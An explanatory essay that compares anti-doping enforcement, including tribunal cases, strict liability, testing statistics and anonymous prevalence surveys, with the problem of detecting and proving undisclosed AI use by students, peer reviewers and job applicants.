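# What anti-doping enforcement teaches about detecting undisclosed AI assistance

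## How anti-doping works and why it is compared with AI use

Anti-doping is the system sport uses to keep banned drugs and methods, such as blood transfusions, out of competition. Officials publish a list of banned substances, collect urine and blood samples, send them to approved laboratories, and suspend athletes whose samples contain a listed substance. Athletes know this process in advance, and those who dope plan around it.

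Schools, scientific journals and employers now have a problem similar to doping in sport. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone with a phone has been able to get a fluent answer from an AI system. Some people use these systems where the rules forbid it, or don't declare their use when they must, and both count as undisclosed AI assistance. Whether sport's experience helps depends on what anti-doping officials do in practice, which is easiest to see in a single case.

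### One doping case from start to finish

Twinkle Chaudhary, a 30-year-old middle-distance runner from India, competed at the Asian Athletics Championships in Gumi, South Korea, in May 2025. Sport Resolutions' published tribunal decision, *World Athletics v Twinkle Chaudhary* (2026), describes in full what followed.

The Athletics Integrity Unit (AIU), which polices doping for the sport's world governing body, chose to test Chaudhary because her results had recently improved dramatically. She later argued that being singled out was suspicious, since officials had tested her after a heat but none of the other runners in it. Targeted testing is ordinary practice, however. The International Testing Agency, which runs tests for sports federations and event organisers, explains that most testing targets particular people, and that even its "random" tests follow criteria fixed beforehand, such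 as a podium finish.

UK Anti-Doping's *The Testing Process* explains to athletes how urine samples are collected. An official arrives without warning, and from then on a chaperone keeps the athlete in sight. The athlete chooses a sealed kit. An official of the same sex watches the urine leave the body, because an unobserved athlete could hand over someone else's. The athlete divides at least 90 millilitres between two bottles, A and B, closes the tamper-evident lids, checks that the code numbers match, and lists any medicines and supplements taken in the past seven days. The laboratory receives the code numbers but not the athlete's name.

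Chemists test the A sample and keep the B sample in storage. A laboratory in Seoul found two metabolites (breakdown products) of methyltestosterone, a synthetic anabolic steroid, in Chaudhary's A sample. This result is called an adverse analytical finding. Laboratories report some substances only above a set level, but they report any amount of methyltestosterone.

The AIU notified Chaudhary on 24 June 2025 and provisionally suspended her the same day. She had the right to have her B sample analysed to check the first result, but on 11 July she told the AIU that she could not afford it. Under the rules, the A sample is sufficient proof when an athlete waives the B sample analysis.

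A panel of three heard the case by video in February 2026. The presence of the steroid was itself the offence, so the athlete's intentions affected only the length of the ban, which would be four years unless she could show that she had not meant to dope. She had tested her supplements and found nothing, so she had no explanation for the steroid. She pointed to her clean record and her fourth place in the race. The panel answered that a bare denial could not be enough, because every athlete would make one and the system would break down.

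Chaudhary also asked for a DNA test to establish whether the urine was hers. The panel saw no sign of tampering and refused, though with some unease. It wrote that an athlete who believes she is innocent has "virtually no opportunity to explore how the positive finding may have occurred", and it urged the AIU to allow such tests in future when the athlete pays. Just under nine months after she gave the sample, the panel banned her until 23 June 2029 and struck out her results from the championships.

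The AIU needed an unbroken chain of custody for her sample, from her body to the laboratory, and many of the awkward steps in collecting a sample exist to provide it. It did not have to show how or when the steroid got into her body, and it called no witness to her taking it.

### Where the system came from

The international athletics federation banned stimulants in 1928, according to Sport Integrity Australia's *The History of Anti‑Doping*, but nobody tested athletes for them at the time. Chemists had tested the saliva of racehorses since the 1910s. Sport moved to test people because of the death of the Danish cyclist Knud Enemark Jensen at the 1960 Olympics, after which an autopsy found traces of amphetamine. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) responded by creating a medical commission, in 1961 according to *Brief History of Anti-Doping* (2017). It drew up a first banned list in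 1967 and introduced testing at the Winter and Summer Games of 1968.

De Boer (2022), a biochemist who once directed the anti-doping laboratory in Lisbon, recalls in *Sports Doping* that laboratories in the 1970s used equipment that could not reliably tell one compound from another, so some athletes faced false accusations. Those errors led the authorities to adopt mass spectrometry, which identifies a compound from the masses of its molecule and fragments and is still the standard method.

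Improved drug testing did not prevent the 1998 Tour de France doping scandal. Days before the race, customs officers stopped Willy Voet, who worked for the Festina cycling team, in a car carrying testosterone, growth hormone, amphetamines and syringes. Police searches and interrogations then exposed organised doping at two teams, while the race's ordinary doping controls caught no riders.

The IOC called a conference in Lausanne the following February, which led to the founding of the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) on 10 November 1999. Sport and governments fund WADA equally and are equally represented in it, according to the International Testing Agency. WADA maintains the banned list, the laboratory standards and the common rulebook, the World Anti-Doping Code, which dates from 2004. A revised Code, which WADA approved in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sport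 Integrity Australia. Getting nearly every country to apply one rulebook is still difficult. In December 2026, WADA's president, Witold Bańka, said that more than 60 countries had not finished preparing for the revised Code, as Euronews' *WADA prepares for new anti-doping code to take effect* (2026) reported.

### Hidden AI help in exams, science and hiring

AI use has no such uniform system. Undisclosed AI assistance occurs in different institutions, each with its own rules, and the clearest recent example comes from a university.

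Roberto Serrano teaches an advanced course in mathematical economics at Brown University. After a gunman killed two students on campus in December 2025, Serrano wanted to spare his class the strain of an exam room, so in March 2026 he set a midterm that students were to take at home without books or other help. Fortune (2026) reported that 40 of the 86 students who took it scored 100. The median was 98, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (2026). In earlier years the average had ranged from the 60s to the 80s. Serrano and the teaching assistants then gave the exam to ChatGPT. According to Svrluga's *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (2026), it answered one problem with an odd, convoluted argument where a direct proof would have worked, and numerous students had submitted the same argument.

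The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’* reported that the average dropped from 96 to 48 when Serrano moved the final exam into a classroom. Eighteen students had left the course after the announcement, and nine more skipped the exam. According to Tom's Hardware, two of the 59 students who took it scored within 10% of their midterm score.

This evidence is very hard to explain away for the class as a whole, but it is much weaker for any one student. Some people do badly on a second exam for ordinary reasons, and 48 is so far below the old averages that the final may have been harder, or the class may have learned less because it had less need to. Serrano could be nearly certain of mass cheating and still be unable to say that a given student with a perfect midterm cheated.

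In November 2026, the Delhi High Court observed that using AI tools to get answers in an exam justifies a stricter punishment than merely having a mobile phone there, according to *Using AI Tools During Exams Undermines Fairness, Justifies Stricter Punishment* (Thapliyal, 2026).

In science, authors may usually use AI for some of the writing if they declare it. In 2024 the journal *Surfaces and Interfaces* published a paper on lithium batteries whose introduction began with a chatbot's preamble, "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic", which the authors, reviewers and editors had all left in. The journal later retracted the paper, citing undeclared AI use among its reasons. Peer reviewers may also be tempted to use AI without declaring it, because they can paste a confidential manuscript into a chatbot and send back the result, and the editor sees only a finished report.

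In early 2025 Roy Lee, a student at Columbia University, published a recording of himself using a program he had helped write to get through an Amazon programming interview. The program read the problem from his screen and displayed an AI-written solution in a window that the interviewer could not see over screen sharing. Lee then sold the program to other applicants.

These cases came to light because Serrano saw marks too good to believe, the battery researchers forgot to delete a sentence, and Lee boasted, not because of any laboratory test. A more careful student who aimed for 85 and reworded the proof would probably have gone undetected.

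### Four quantities

Any check, whether a urine test or a program that inspects essays, sorts people into flagged and not flagged. It can flag someone who broke no rule or miss someone who did. Four numbers describe how well it works.

- The **false-positive rate** is the share of innocent cases that the test flags.
- The **detection rate** is the share of guilty cases that it flags.
- **Prevalence** is the share of all cases that are in fact guilty.
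- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged cases that are in fact guilty.

Suppose 1,000 students hand in essays and 100 of them used AI against the rules, so that prevalence is 10%. A detector flags 80 of those 100 (a detection rate of 80%) and 9 of the 900 honest students (a false-positive rate of 1%). It has flagged 89 essays, and 80 of their authors are guilty. The positive predictive value is 80/89, or about 90%. In general:

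positive predictive value = (prevalence × detection rate) ÷ (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

The chance that a flagged student cheated depends on how common cheating is, as well as on the detector's error rates. If only 10 of the 1,000 students had cheated, the same detector would flag 8 of them along with about 10 honest students, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. A 1% false positive rate therefore doesn't mean that a flagged student is 99% likely to be guilty, though people often read it that way.

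Adaptation has a similar effect. If the 100 cheats in the earlier example learn to reword their essays until the detector catches only 20 of them, it still flags 9 honest students. False accusations then rise from 9 of 89 to 9 of 29, so a flag becomes weaker evidence of cheating even though the detector hasn't changed.

### The comparison and its limits

People were calling ChatGPT "steroids" for the mind almost as soon as it appeared. Akbari (2024) took the comparison further in *The AI Cheating Crisis*, an opinion article in the American newspaper *Education Week*, arguing that education needs a body like WADA to define cheating with AI and set standards for preventing and detecting it. Akbari founded Rosalyn.ai, an exam-integrity company, which is relevant because the article's most concrete remedy is to supervise every exam so closely that nobody can use AI.

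Akbari compares AI use with doping because both can spread through pressure from rivals. The cyclist Lance Armstrong said it was impossible to win the Tour de France without doping, and Akbari expects students to reason the same way once enough of their classmates use ChatGPT. Akbari cites a survey of 1,000 college-age students in which 89% admitted using it for homework and 48% for a test or quiz at home. The homework figure is weaker evidence of cheating than it seems, since some teachers allow such use, but the figure for tests and quizzes is more worrying.

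Akbari also responds to the argument that everyone should be free to use drugs or AI. In sport, the usual answer is that drugs damage athletes' health. For AI, Akbari instead appeals to the purpose of education, comparing it to weightlifting. People lift weights for the effect on their bodies, so the existence of forklifts is no reason to stop. This is a sound reason for students to write their own essays, but a weaker one in hiring, where an employer may only want the work done.

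*AI is Our Steroid Cheating Crisis*, published in the academic-cheating newsletter The Cheat Sheet, endorsed nearly all of this but doubted that anyone would set up such a body. It also objected to Akbari's dismissal of AI detectors as "easily duped", arguing that people still lock their doors even though burglars can break the locks. The reply is fair as far as it goes, but detectors sometimes flag innocent people, a problem that locks don't have.

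Dopers and AI cheats both rely on an aid that spectators or examiners cannot see, and both have a lot to gain from it. Most importantly, both learn how to avoid detection. *World Athletics v Yousef Mohammed Al-Asiri* (Sport Resolutions, 2025) concerns a Saudi distance runner who had used two versions of the blood-boosting hormone EPO. His lawyer, drawing on an expert witness, explained that athletes had combined the two about ten years earlier to confuse the tests, and that the tests had since caught up. De Boer notes that laboratories may hold back details of their methods so that dopers cannot use them, and this makes it harder for an innocent athlete to mount a defence.

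The most important difference is that doping can leave physical proof. Methyltestosterone is a synthetic drug that the body does not make, so finding its metabolites in a runner's sample proves that the drug entered the body. A text contains only words, and a person could have written any of them. Natural testosterone is a closer parallel because every athlete's body produces it. For years laboratories could judge only whether the balance of hormones in a sample looked abnormal, which according to de Boer also led to false accusations. In the 2000s they gained a more reliable method, which measures carbon isotopes to distinguish manufactured testosterone from the body's own. A detector that judges an essay by its wording is roughly at the stage testosterone testing had reached before that method.

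Sport also tests relatively few people, so it can send a trained official to watch each athlete give a urine sample. There are millions of students, and Akbari concedes that a part-time instructor with hundreds of them cannot supervise every online test without raising costs considerably.

Anti-doping rules are also more uniform than rules on AI use. Sport allows exemptions for medical need, but WADA's list bans methyltestosterone at all times, for every athlete in every country, so once the laboratory had found it, there was little left to dispute except intent. AI use has no such list. One teacher may allow a chatbot for checking grammar but not for drafting, another may allow both, and a journal may accept either if the author declares it. Proof that a student used ChatGPT therefore shows little about whether the student broke a rule until someone establishes what the student used it for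 and what the instructions were.

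## Writing a rule whose breach can be proved

The AIU could prove its case against Chaudhary with a laboratory report because WADA defines the main doping offence by something a laboratory can find. Under WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), a banned substance in the athlete's sample is enough to prove the offence, even if the athlete did not know about it and was not careless. Lawyers call this strict liability.

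### The banned list and strict liability

The offence depends on a list, which WADA publishes at least once a year. WADA can ban a substance that meets any two of three criteria: it can improve performance, it can endanger health, or its use violates the "spirit of sport", which WADA defines through values such as respect and equality. It can also ban drugs that hide other drugs. An athlete at a hearing cannot argue that a drug doesn't belong on the list, so the panel never has to decide whether the drug improved the athlete's performance. Any reported amount is an offence, unless WADA has set a limit for that substance.

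There are good reasons to leave intent out of the offence. Athletes know what they ate, which supplements they took and who treated them, while officials have only urine samples. If officials had to prove intent, most dopers could escape by denying it. Many doped athletes who get caught already blame contamination, whether in public, at the hearing or, very often, both, according to WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide*. Leaving intent out also protects other competitors, since a steroid may give a runner an advantage however it got into the body.

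Officials must prove the offence to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction", a standard between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. To get a shorter ban, the athlete generally has to prove any excuse on the balance of probabilities. This is difficult for innocent athletes, who often don't know how the drug got into their bodies.

WADA has built other offences around events that officials can record. An athlete commits an offence by refusing to give a sample, or by missing a test or failing to report their whereabouts a total of three times within twelve months. Without such rules, a doper could simply avoid the test.

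### What strict liability costs innocent athletes

Some farmers give livestock clenbuterol to promote growth, and athletes who eat the meat can test positive. The cyclist Alberto Contador blamed beef for his positive test at the 2010 Tour de France, but the rule set no minimum level for a violation. WADA denied at the time that it was about to introduce one, according to Cyclingnews' *WADA says no plan to introduce clenbuterol threshold*. A threshold would have been simple, but a low reading may come from either a contaminated meal or the last traces of a real dose.

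Until 2019, laboratories had to report any clenbuterol as an adverse analytical finding, so officials could not investigate the meat first. WADA's *Stakeholder Notice regarding meat contamination* (2019) announced that laboratories could now report an "atypical finding" instead. Sport Resolutions explains that since 2021 laboratories have reported clenbuterol and three other growth promoters this way at or below 5 nanograms per millilitre, and officials then investigate. Sports Integrity Initiative (2021) noted that low readings still matter under this guidance, but that it changes the burden of proof.

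The change came too late for some athletes, and money had affected the outcome for others. The law firm Mills & Reeve describes how an athlete named Intanton avoided a ban by presenting expert evidence and having meat samples tested. The firm notes that athletes who cannot afford such a defence could face bans of two to four years. Chaudhary, the Indian runner, could not even afford to have her B sample analysed.

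Strict liability also depends on officials applying it strictly. In January 2021 the China Anti-Doping Agency (CHINADA) took 60 urine samples at a national swimming meet. According to Sport Integrity Australia's *WADA on contamination case involving Chinese swimmers*, 28 of them, from 23 swimmers, contained very low levels of the banned heart drug trimetazidine. The swimmers came from different regions and clubs. Several went from negative to positive within hours, which WADA considered incompatible with deliberate doping, and three swimmers who had stayed in another hotel tested negative. CHINADA blamed contamination and brought no charges.

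Contamination was a plausible explanation, but CHINADA had skipped the procedure for testing it. Eric Cottier, a prosecutor whom WADA asked to review the case, wrote in WADA's *Final Cottier Report* (2024) that CHINADA never formally notified the swimmers of their results, so it imposed no provisional suspensions and held no hearings. Cottier's legal expert noted tiny deliberate doses might also produce alternating positive and negative results, and thought WADA could have investigated further. WADA replied that the swimmers could hardly have traced the source themselves during the pandemic.

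WADA did not appeal. It said it was "not in a position to disprove" contamination, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Chinese swimmers who competed in Tokyo Olympics failed doping tests* (2024), but under strict liability the swimmers should have had to prove it. Cottier judged the decision reasonable because WADA had no evidence for another explanation. He accepted that competitors might feel a sense of injustice, and they had reason to, whether or not the 23 swimmers were innocent.

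The tennis player Jannik Sinner went through the full procedure after twice testing positive for low levels of clostebol, an anabolic steroid, in March 2024. According to the International Tennis Integrity Agency's *Independent tribunal rules No Fault or Negligence*, a member of his team had been using a clostebol spray on a cut on their own skin while giving him daily massages. The tribunal accepted this explanation and imposed no ban, though Sinner lost his prize money and ranking points from the tournament where he first tested positive.

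WADA appealed, seeking a ban of up to two years (ANSA, *Sinner accepts 3-mt ban in WADA deal over clostebol*, 2025). It argued that an athlete is responsible for the negligence of the people around him (CBS News, *Tennis world No. 1 Jannik Sinner gets 3-month ban*). The two sides settled on three months, which ITIA (2025) said was possible only by agreement. The law firm Bird & Bird explains the old rules behind this in its guide, *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*. A panel could be lenient about a contaminated product, such as a supplement, but when the drug arrived by touch, it could only find no fault and impose no ban, or find some fault and impose at least a year.

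From January 2027 the lenient rule will cover any "Contaminated Source", including food, shared facilities and contact with another person. Panels will be able to choose any penalty from a reprimand to a two-year ban, so they could impose a three-month ban by themselves.

WADA also lets athletes who never find the source have a four-year ban cut to two years if reliable scientific evidence shows that the result doesn't fit intentional use. A tiny amount of the drug might qualify, for example, if the breakdown products show that it entered the body very recently. In its comment on the article, WADA calls this exception the "narrowest of corridors", and an athlete in Chaudhary's position would need much more than a clean record to get the reduction.

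Because of the Chinese case, an anti-doping organisation that wants to drop an apparently sound positive result must now notify the athlete, impose any mandatory suspension and obtain a written opinion from an independent expert. It can still reject the expert's advice, but it risks sanctions if an appeal shows there was an offence.

### Wording a rule on AI use

Suppose a teacher allows AI only for copy-editing. One student writes an essay and asks a chatbot to improve the wording. Another asks the chatbot for an essay and changes a few sentences. Both hand in text that a chatbot largely worded, but only the second has broken the rule. Even a perfect AI-text detector could not tell the essays apart, because the breach depends on how each was produced.

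Sport can permit limited use of some drugs because laboratories can measure them. Athletes may inhale salbutamol, an asthma medicine, up to a set dose, and laboratories can compare the concentration in their urine with a limit. No measurement of an essay shows how much of the thinking came from a chatbot. Other drugs are forbidden only in competition, and for these WADA bases the offence on when officials collect the sample. An athlete who took the drug legally a few days earlier is still guilty if it shows up on race day. An equivalent rule for essays would punish any sign of AI wording, which would in effect ban AI copy-editing too.

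The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) faced this choice when they wrote their 2026 rules for peer reviewers. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes two policies for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Policy A forbids any use in reviewing. Policy B lets reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses or write the review. Reviewers state which policy they want to follow, and authors can insist on Policy A for their papers if they are willing to review under it too.

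The organisers recognised that allowing polishing under Policy B meant they could no longer use certain detection tools to find violations, and they conceded that parts of the policy were not realistically enforceable. Invented content, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, would still be a clear violation.

Policy A is much easier to state, and a breach is much easier to prove, because any use of AI counts. ICML later caught reviewers who broke it. But a total ban also stops a reviewer who writes a careful critique in a second language from using AI to correct the grammar. In ICML's surveys of past reviewers, about 70% said they were likely to use AI for polishing, and about 40% said that being unable to write with it would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing. Only 224 of the 1,600 people contacted replied, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a ban would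 drive away some honest reviewers and tempt others to break it over something harmless.

Journals that allow declared AI use make the missing declaration the offence, but they still have to prove the use. This was easy for the battery paper in *Surfaces and Interfaces*, which still contained a chatbot's preamble. In 2026 ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, went further and rejected without review any paper with extensive undisclosed AI use. It used detectors only to pick out papers for closer inspection, and acted only when a senior reviewer found concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references. This protected innocent authors from detector errors, but it also meant that ICLR mostly punished carelessness, since an author who let a chatbot write the whole paper and then checked every reference would leave little concrete evidence.

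A disclosure rule can also put honest authors at a disadvantage. Suppose a paper has a 30% chance of acceptance, and declaring AI use cuts this to 25% because reviewers read it with more suspicion. If the journal catches and rejects a share *p* of the papers whose authors hide AI use, such a paper's chance of acceptance is 30% × (1 − *p*), which is better than 25% whenever *p* is below one in six. A journal that examines only papers with declarations catches no hidden use. To make honesty worthwhile, a journal has to check papers without declarations at least as closely as those with them, and not hold permitted, declared use against the author.

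ICML has adopted something close to strict liability for other abuses. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warn that submitting low-quality AI-generated papers may lead to the rejection of every paper by any of the offending paper's authors, whether or not that author knew. A senior researcher can be penalized for a student's use of a chatbot, much as Sinner was penalized because of a massage. The rule gives group leaders a strong reason to read the papers that carry their names, but it is harsh on a co-author who contributed one honest experiment.

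### Could declared AI use work like a medical exemption?

An athlete who needs a banned drug for medical reasons can apply for a therapeutic use exemption, normally before taking it. National anti-doping organisations or international federations decide, and WADA can review and reverse their decisions. Laboratories test exempt athletes like everyone else, and a positive result is not an offence if it is consistent with the exemption. Athletes have a reason to apply because they may otherwise be caught.

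People have abused the system of medical exemptions. According to testimony that the US Anti-Doping Agency published in 2012, Lance Armstrong's team answered a positive test for a corticosteroid at the 1999 Tour de France with a backdated prescription for a cream to treat saddle sores. In 2018 a British parliamentary committee concluded that the cycling team Sky had used a corticosteroid to improve riders' performance as well as to treat illness, while staying within the rules. Bradley Wiggins, who had an exemption for the drug before winning the 2012 Tour, denied using it to improve his performance. Requiring approval in advance makes it harder to backdate an excuse, but does little to stop a doctor from exaggerating an illness.

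A university could copy much of this. It could give a dyslexic student written permission to use a named tool for spelling and grammar, with someone other than the student's own teacher making the decision. But compliance would be harder to check. A laboratory can often tell whether the amount of a drug fits the permitted treatment, but an examiner can't tell from an essay whether the student used AI only for spelling and grammar. Permission could even make cheating easier to hide, because the student could attribute any trace of AI to the permitted use. And students who expect never to be caught have no reason to apply. The system would work better if students with permission had to keep their drafts, because an examiner can prove that a draft is missing, just as anti-doping officials can prove that an athlete missed a test.

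WADA's treatment of missing paperwork would be easier to adopt. Under the 2027 Code, athletes who failed to apply for an exemption but can show that their use met the medical criteria get a fixed two-month ban. A journal could likewise set a small, fixed penalty for authors who forgot to declare a use it would have allowed, and reserve rejection for forbidden use.

### Enforcing a rule that may be wrong

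The argument so far has assumed that catching more rule-breakers is good. In *Should we use AI to detect doping?*, the philosophers Holmen, Petersen and Ryberg argue that this holds only if the doping rules are morally defensible, which they think is far from clear. Kayser, Mauron and Miah (2007), in *Current anti-doping policy*, had already argued that the rules rest on unsupported assumptions about a "level playing field" and dubious claims about protecting athletes' health. Athletes cannot challenge the banned list at a hearing, so if a substance is wrongly listed, better tests would lead to more unjust bans.

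Holmen and colleagues add that a more accurate system can do more harm even when the rules are ideal, because some errors are worse than others. If a test misses 95 dopers and accuses 5 innocent athletes, and its replacement misses 40 and accuses 20, total errors fall from 100 to 60 but false accusations quadruple. The replacement is worse if accusing an innocent athlete is more than about 3.7 times as bad as missing a doper.

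The usual reply to the first argument starts from consent. *The Meaning of "Clean" in Anti-doping Education and Decision Making* holds that athletes who break rules they signed up to are cheating, but leaves open whether the rules should exist. On this view, a doper wrongs the competitors who followed the rule, even if the rule is foolish, and enforcement protects them. The reply is convincing about competitors, but consent is weak when WADA requires athletes to accept the rules in order to take part. A professional cyclist cannot choose a different rulebook, just as a student on a compulsory course cannot choose a different AI policy.

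ICML's reviewers had more of a choice, so those who opted for Policy A and used a chatbot anyway have little to complain about if they are caught. But consent doesn't answer the argument about errors, because reviewers who agreed not to use AI didn't agree to lose their own papers when software misjudged their prose.

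## Estimating how much goes undetected

Nobody can judge how far to trust a positive test without an estimate of how common doping is, and officials cannot get that estimate by counting the people they catch. The doping statistics include Chaudhary but omit any runner who stopped taking the same steroid early enough to test negative.

### What the testing figures count

Laboratories analysed 288,865 samples in 2023 and reported adverse findings in 0.80% of them, up from 0.77% in 2022, according to AthleticsAfrica's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. Athletics Illustrated's *India is the most doped country for third consecutive year* reports that the number of samples grew by 3.2% in 2024, which makes about 298,000. The *Activity Report* (2026) of AFLD, the French anti-doping agency, gives that year's worldwide rate as 0.78%. WADA generally publishes its totals more than a year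 late, so 2024 is the latest year with a worldwide figure. The rate was higher before the pandemic, at 0.97% in 2019, according to WADA's *2021 Anti-Doping Testing Figures* (2023), but it has stayed below 1% throughout.

These percentages don't show that fewer than 1% of athletes dope, because they are percentages of samples and officials test many athletes more than once. The International Testing Agency's 2025 programme collected 41,770 samples from 17,300 athletes, about 2.4 each (ITA, 2026). Some findings also have a legitimate explanation. France closed 25 cases without a sanction in 2025, 16 of them because the athlete had a valid medical exemption. Worldwide, SwimSwam's *2023 Saw Significant Uptick in Positive Doping Cases* lists 2,301 adverse findings and 2,005 sanctions for 2023.

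These corrections are small. The dopers who test negative matter far more, and the testing figures contain no information about them. In terms of the four quantities defined earlier:

share flagged = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Suppose laboratories never make a false accusation, so the last term is zero. A flagged share of 0.8% then fits a sport in which 1% of athletes dope and the tests catch 80% of them, but it fits equally well if 10% dope and the tests catch 8%, or if 40% dope and the tests catch 2%. There is one equation with two unknowns, and testing more athletes in the same way doesn't add another equation.

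Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. India's agency found 260 positives in 7,113 samples in 2024, or 3.7%, according to Dawn's *WADA names India worst doping offender for third straight year* (2025). China found 43 in 24,214, or 0.2%, according to *India tops world body's doping numbers again* (Srivastava, 2025). Indian athletes may dope more, but the twentyfold gap could also arise because Indian officials chose better targets or Chinese dopers were better at passing tests. In 2025, up to 16 December, India's rate fell to 1.6% (110 positives in 7,068 tests). A halving of doping is only one possible explanation. That December, some events at India's University Games reportedly had only one athlete because the others had fled from anti-doping officials, and athletes who avoid a test don't add to the number of positives.

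The rate also depends on how officials choose whom to test. In France, 47 testing missions based on specific intelligence in 2025 produced six adverse findings and five other offences, such as refusing a test. The whole annual programme produced 92 adverse findings from 11,159 samples. An agency that acted on more tip-offs would report more doping even if athletes behaved as before. A university's count of AI misconduct cases is no better a measure, since it rises when lecturers become more suspicious and falls when students become more careful.

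### Asking athletes without learning who doped

Researchers can ask athletes directly, but few will admit to doping if the answer could end their careers. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed the randomised response technique to get around this problem. Chance decides which of two questions a person answers, and only that person knows which one it was. Researchers can then estimate how many athletes doped from the total number of yeses, without being able to tell from a "yes" whether that particular athlete did.

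In 2011, with funding from WADA, Ulrich, Pope and colleagues used a version of this method to survey 2,167 athletes at the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar (*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*). About 93% of the athletes they approached agreed to take part.

Using a tablet computer, each athlete was asked to think of someone close to them whose date of birth they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question about whether that person was born in the first half of the year. If it fell later in the month, the athlete answered the real question, which was whether the athlete had knowingly broken the doping rules in the past year by taking a banned drug or using a banned method. The researchers never learned whose birthday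 the athlete had in mind.

They did know how often each question would come up. About 67.1% of days fall after the 10th of the month, so that share of athletes should have answered the doping question. Of the rest, about half should have said yes, since about half of all birthdays fall between January and June. If λ is the share of all athletes who said yes, *p* is 0.671 and π is the share who doped, then

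λ = *p* × π + (1 − *p*) × 0.5

and therefore

π = (λ − (1 − *p*) × 0.5) ÷ *p*

Suppose 457 of 1,000 athletes say yes. About 329 of the 1,000 answered the birthday question, and about 165 of them would have said yes. That leaves 292 yeses from the 671 who answered the doping question, so about 43.6% of them admitted doping. Because the answers are masked, the margin of error here is about one and a half times as wide as it would be if everyone had answered the doping question honestly.

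The estimate was 43.6% for Daegu (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 47.9%) and 57.1% for Doha (52.4% to 61.8%). Officials at the same events found 2 positives among the 440 athletes they tested in Daegu (0.5%) and 24 among the 670 they tested in Doha (3.6%).

The survey covered a whole year, but a urine test can detect a drug only while traces remain, so the gap doesn't mean that the laboratories missed nearly every doped sample. An athlete who used steroids in winter training and stopped in time would truthfully answer yes to the survey in August and also test negative. That athlete still belongs in an estimate of how many dopers escape detection.

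#### How far to trust the 43.6%

Ulrich and colleagues argue that most plausible errors would make their estimates too low. Dopers may have refused the survey more often, or lied despite the masking. Athletes who pressed buttons at random would pull the estimate towards 50%, but this can't explain much of the result. If only 14% had really doped, about four in five athletes would have had to answer at random to produce 43.6%.

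Automatic yeses are a more serious problem. Athletes had to press "yes" twice to reach the survey, and some may have kept pressing it. If the true rate were 14%, only 27% of athletes would have had to do this to produce the same 43.6%. The fastest responders reported the most doping, which is some evidence that this happened. When Ulrich and colleagues removed the fastest 30% or more, the estimates fell to 30–31% in Daegu and 45–49% in Doha. They treat about 30% and 45% as lower bounds, which is reasonable if the automatic answers came mostly from fast responders. But slow, confused athletes could also have pressed the wrong button.

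The researchers had two other reasons for confidence. First, they used the same method in Doha to ask about vitamin, mineral and herbal supplements. It gave an estimate of 70.1%, or 64–65% without the fast responders, close to what other studies of elite athletes had found. A question that nearly everyone should answer "no" would have been a better check against automatic yeses. Second, the method doesn't always produce high numbers. It had given an estimate of only 6.8% for doping among 480 German junior athletes.

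The strongest challenge came from a second set of questions at the same two events. *Hidden Figures* (2022), by Petróczi, who had also worked on the original survey, Cruyff and colleagues, reported the results. Athletes saw several harmless statements and one about doping, and reported only how many were true of them. If there are four harmless statements, each true for half of all people, clean athletes will report two on average, so the amount by which the average for all athletes exceeds two is an estimate of the share who doped. This gave 21.2% for Daegu and 10.6% for Doha, whereas the original survey had put Doha higher. The confidence intervals were wide. The method also put supplement use in Doha at about 9%, which is implausibly low, so it probably undercounted doping there too.

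Two anonymous surveys of the same events produced estimates that differ by a factor of two in Daegu and five in Doha. Respondents who misread or ignore complicated instructions can distort both methods, and Petróczi and colleagues warn against assuming that the higher figure must be closer to the truth.

Blood tests can be used to estimate how common doping is without relying on athletes' honesty. Sottas and colleagues (2011) examined 7,289 blood samples from 2,737 track and field athletes, using markers of the kind recorded in the Athlete Biological Passport, which tracks each athlete's values over time. They knew roughly how the values should be spread among clean athletes and among athletes who had manipulated their blood, so they calculated which mixture of the two best matched their samples. This put the prevalence of blood doping at about 14% on average, ranging from 1% to 48% between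 groups of athletes. The estimate misses anyone who used steroids alone.

A review by de Hon and colleagues, which Ulrich and colleagues cite, put the prevalence of doping in elite sport at 14% to 39%. Even 14% would mean about 62 dopers among the 440 athletes tested in Daegu, where officials found two. The true figure for any one event is uncertain, but all of these methods put it far above the share of positive tests.

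### Measuring AI text in a whole literature

The mixture method also works on text. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, He and Bu (2025) used it on the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published in 5,114 leading journals between January 2021 and June 2025.

AI systems favour certain words. Suppose that "pivotal" appears in 2% of abstracts that people write and 22% of those that a chatbot writes. If it appears in 5% of this year's abstracts, a mixture of 85% human and 15% AI text would account for it, because 0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 22% = 5%. A single word may simply have become fashionable, so He and Bu used all the adjectives in the abstracts. For each word, the model assumes that

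frequency in the collection = (1 − α) × frequency in human text + α × frequency in AI text

where α is the AI share. They then chose the value of α that made the observed words most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood estimation. As with the athletes' survey, the result describes a group and doesn't identify anyone in it. A paper that contains "pivotal" may be entirely human.

There is good evidence that the rise is real. The estimated share increased sharply from 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. Two other word-counting methods gave almost the same trend (correlations of 0.94 and 0.98), but their agreement is limited evidence because all of these methods rely on the assumption that unusual vocabulary comes from AI. ZeroGPT, a commercial detector that He and Bu tried on a small sample, agreed less closely (a correlation of 0.66), which they suggest is because it misses lightly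 edited text. They also concede that formulaic prose in some technical fields and the style of people writing in a second language may inflate their estimates.

#### Policies and disclosure

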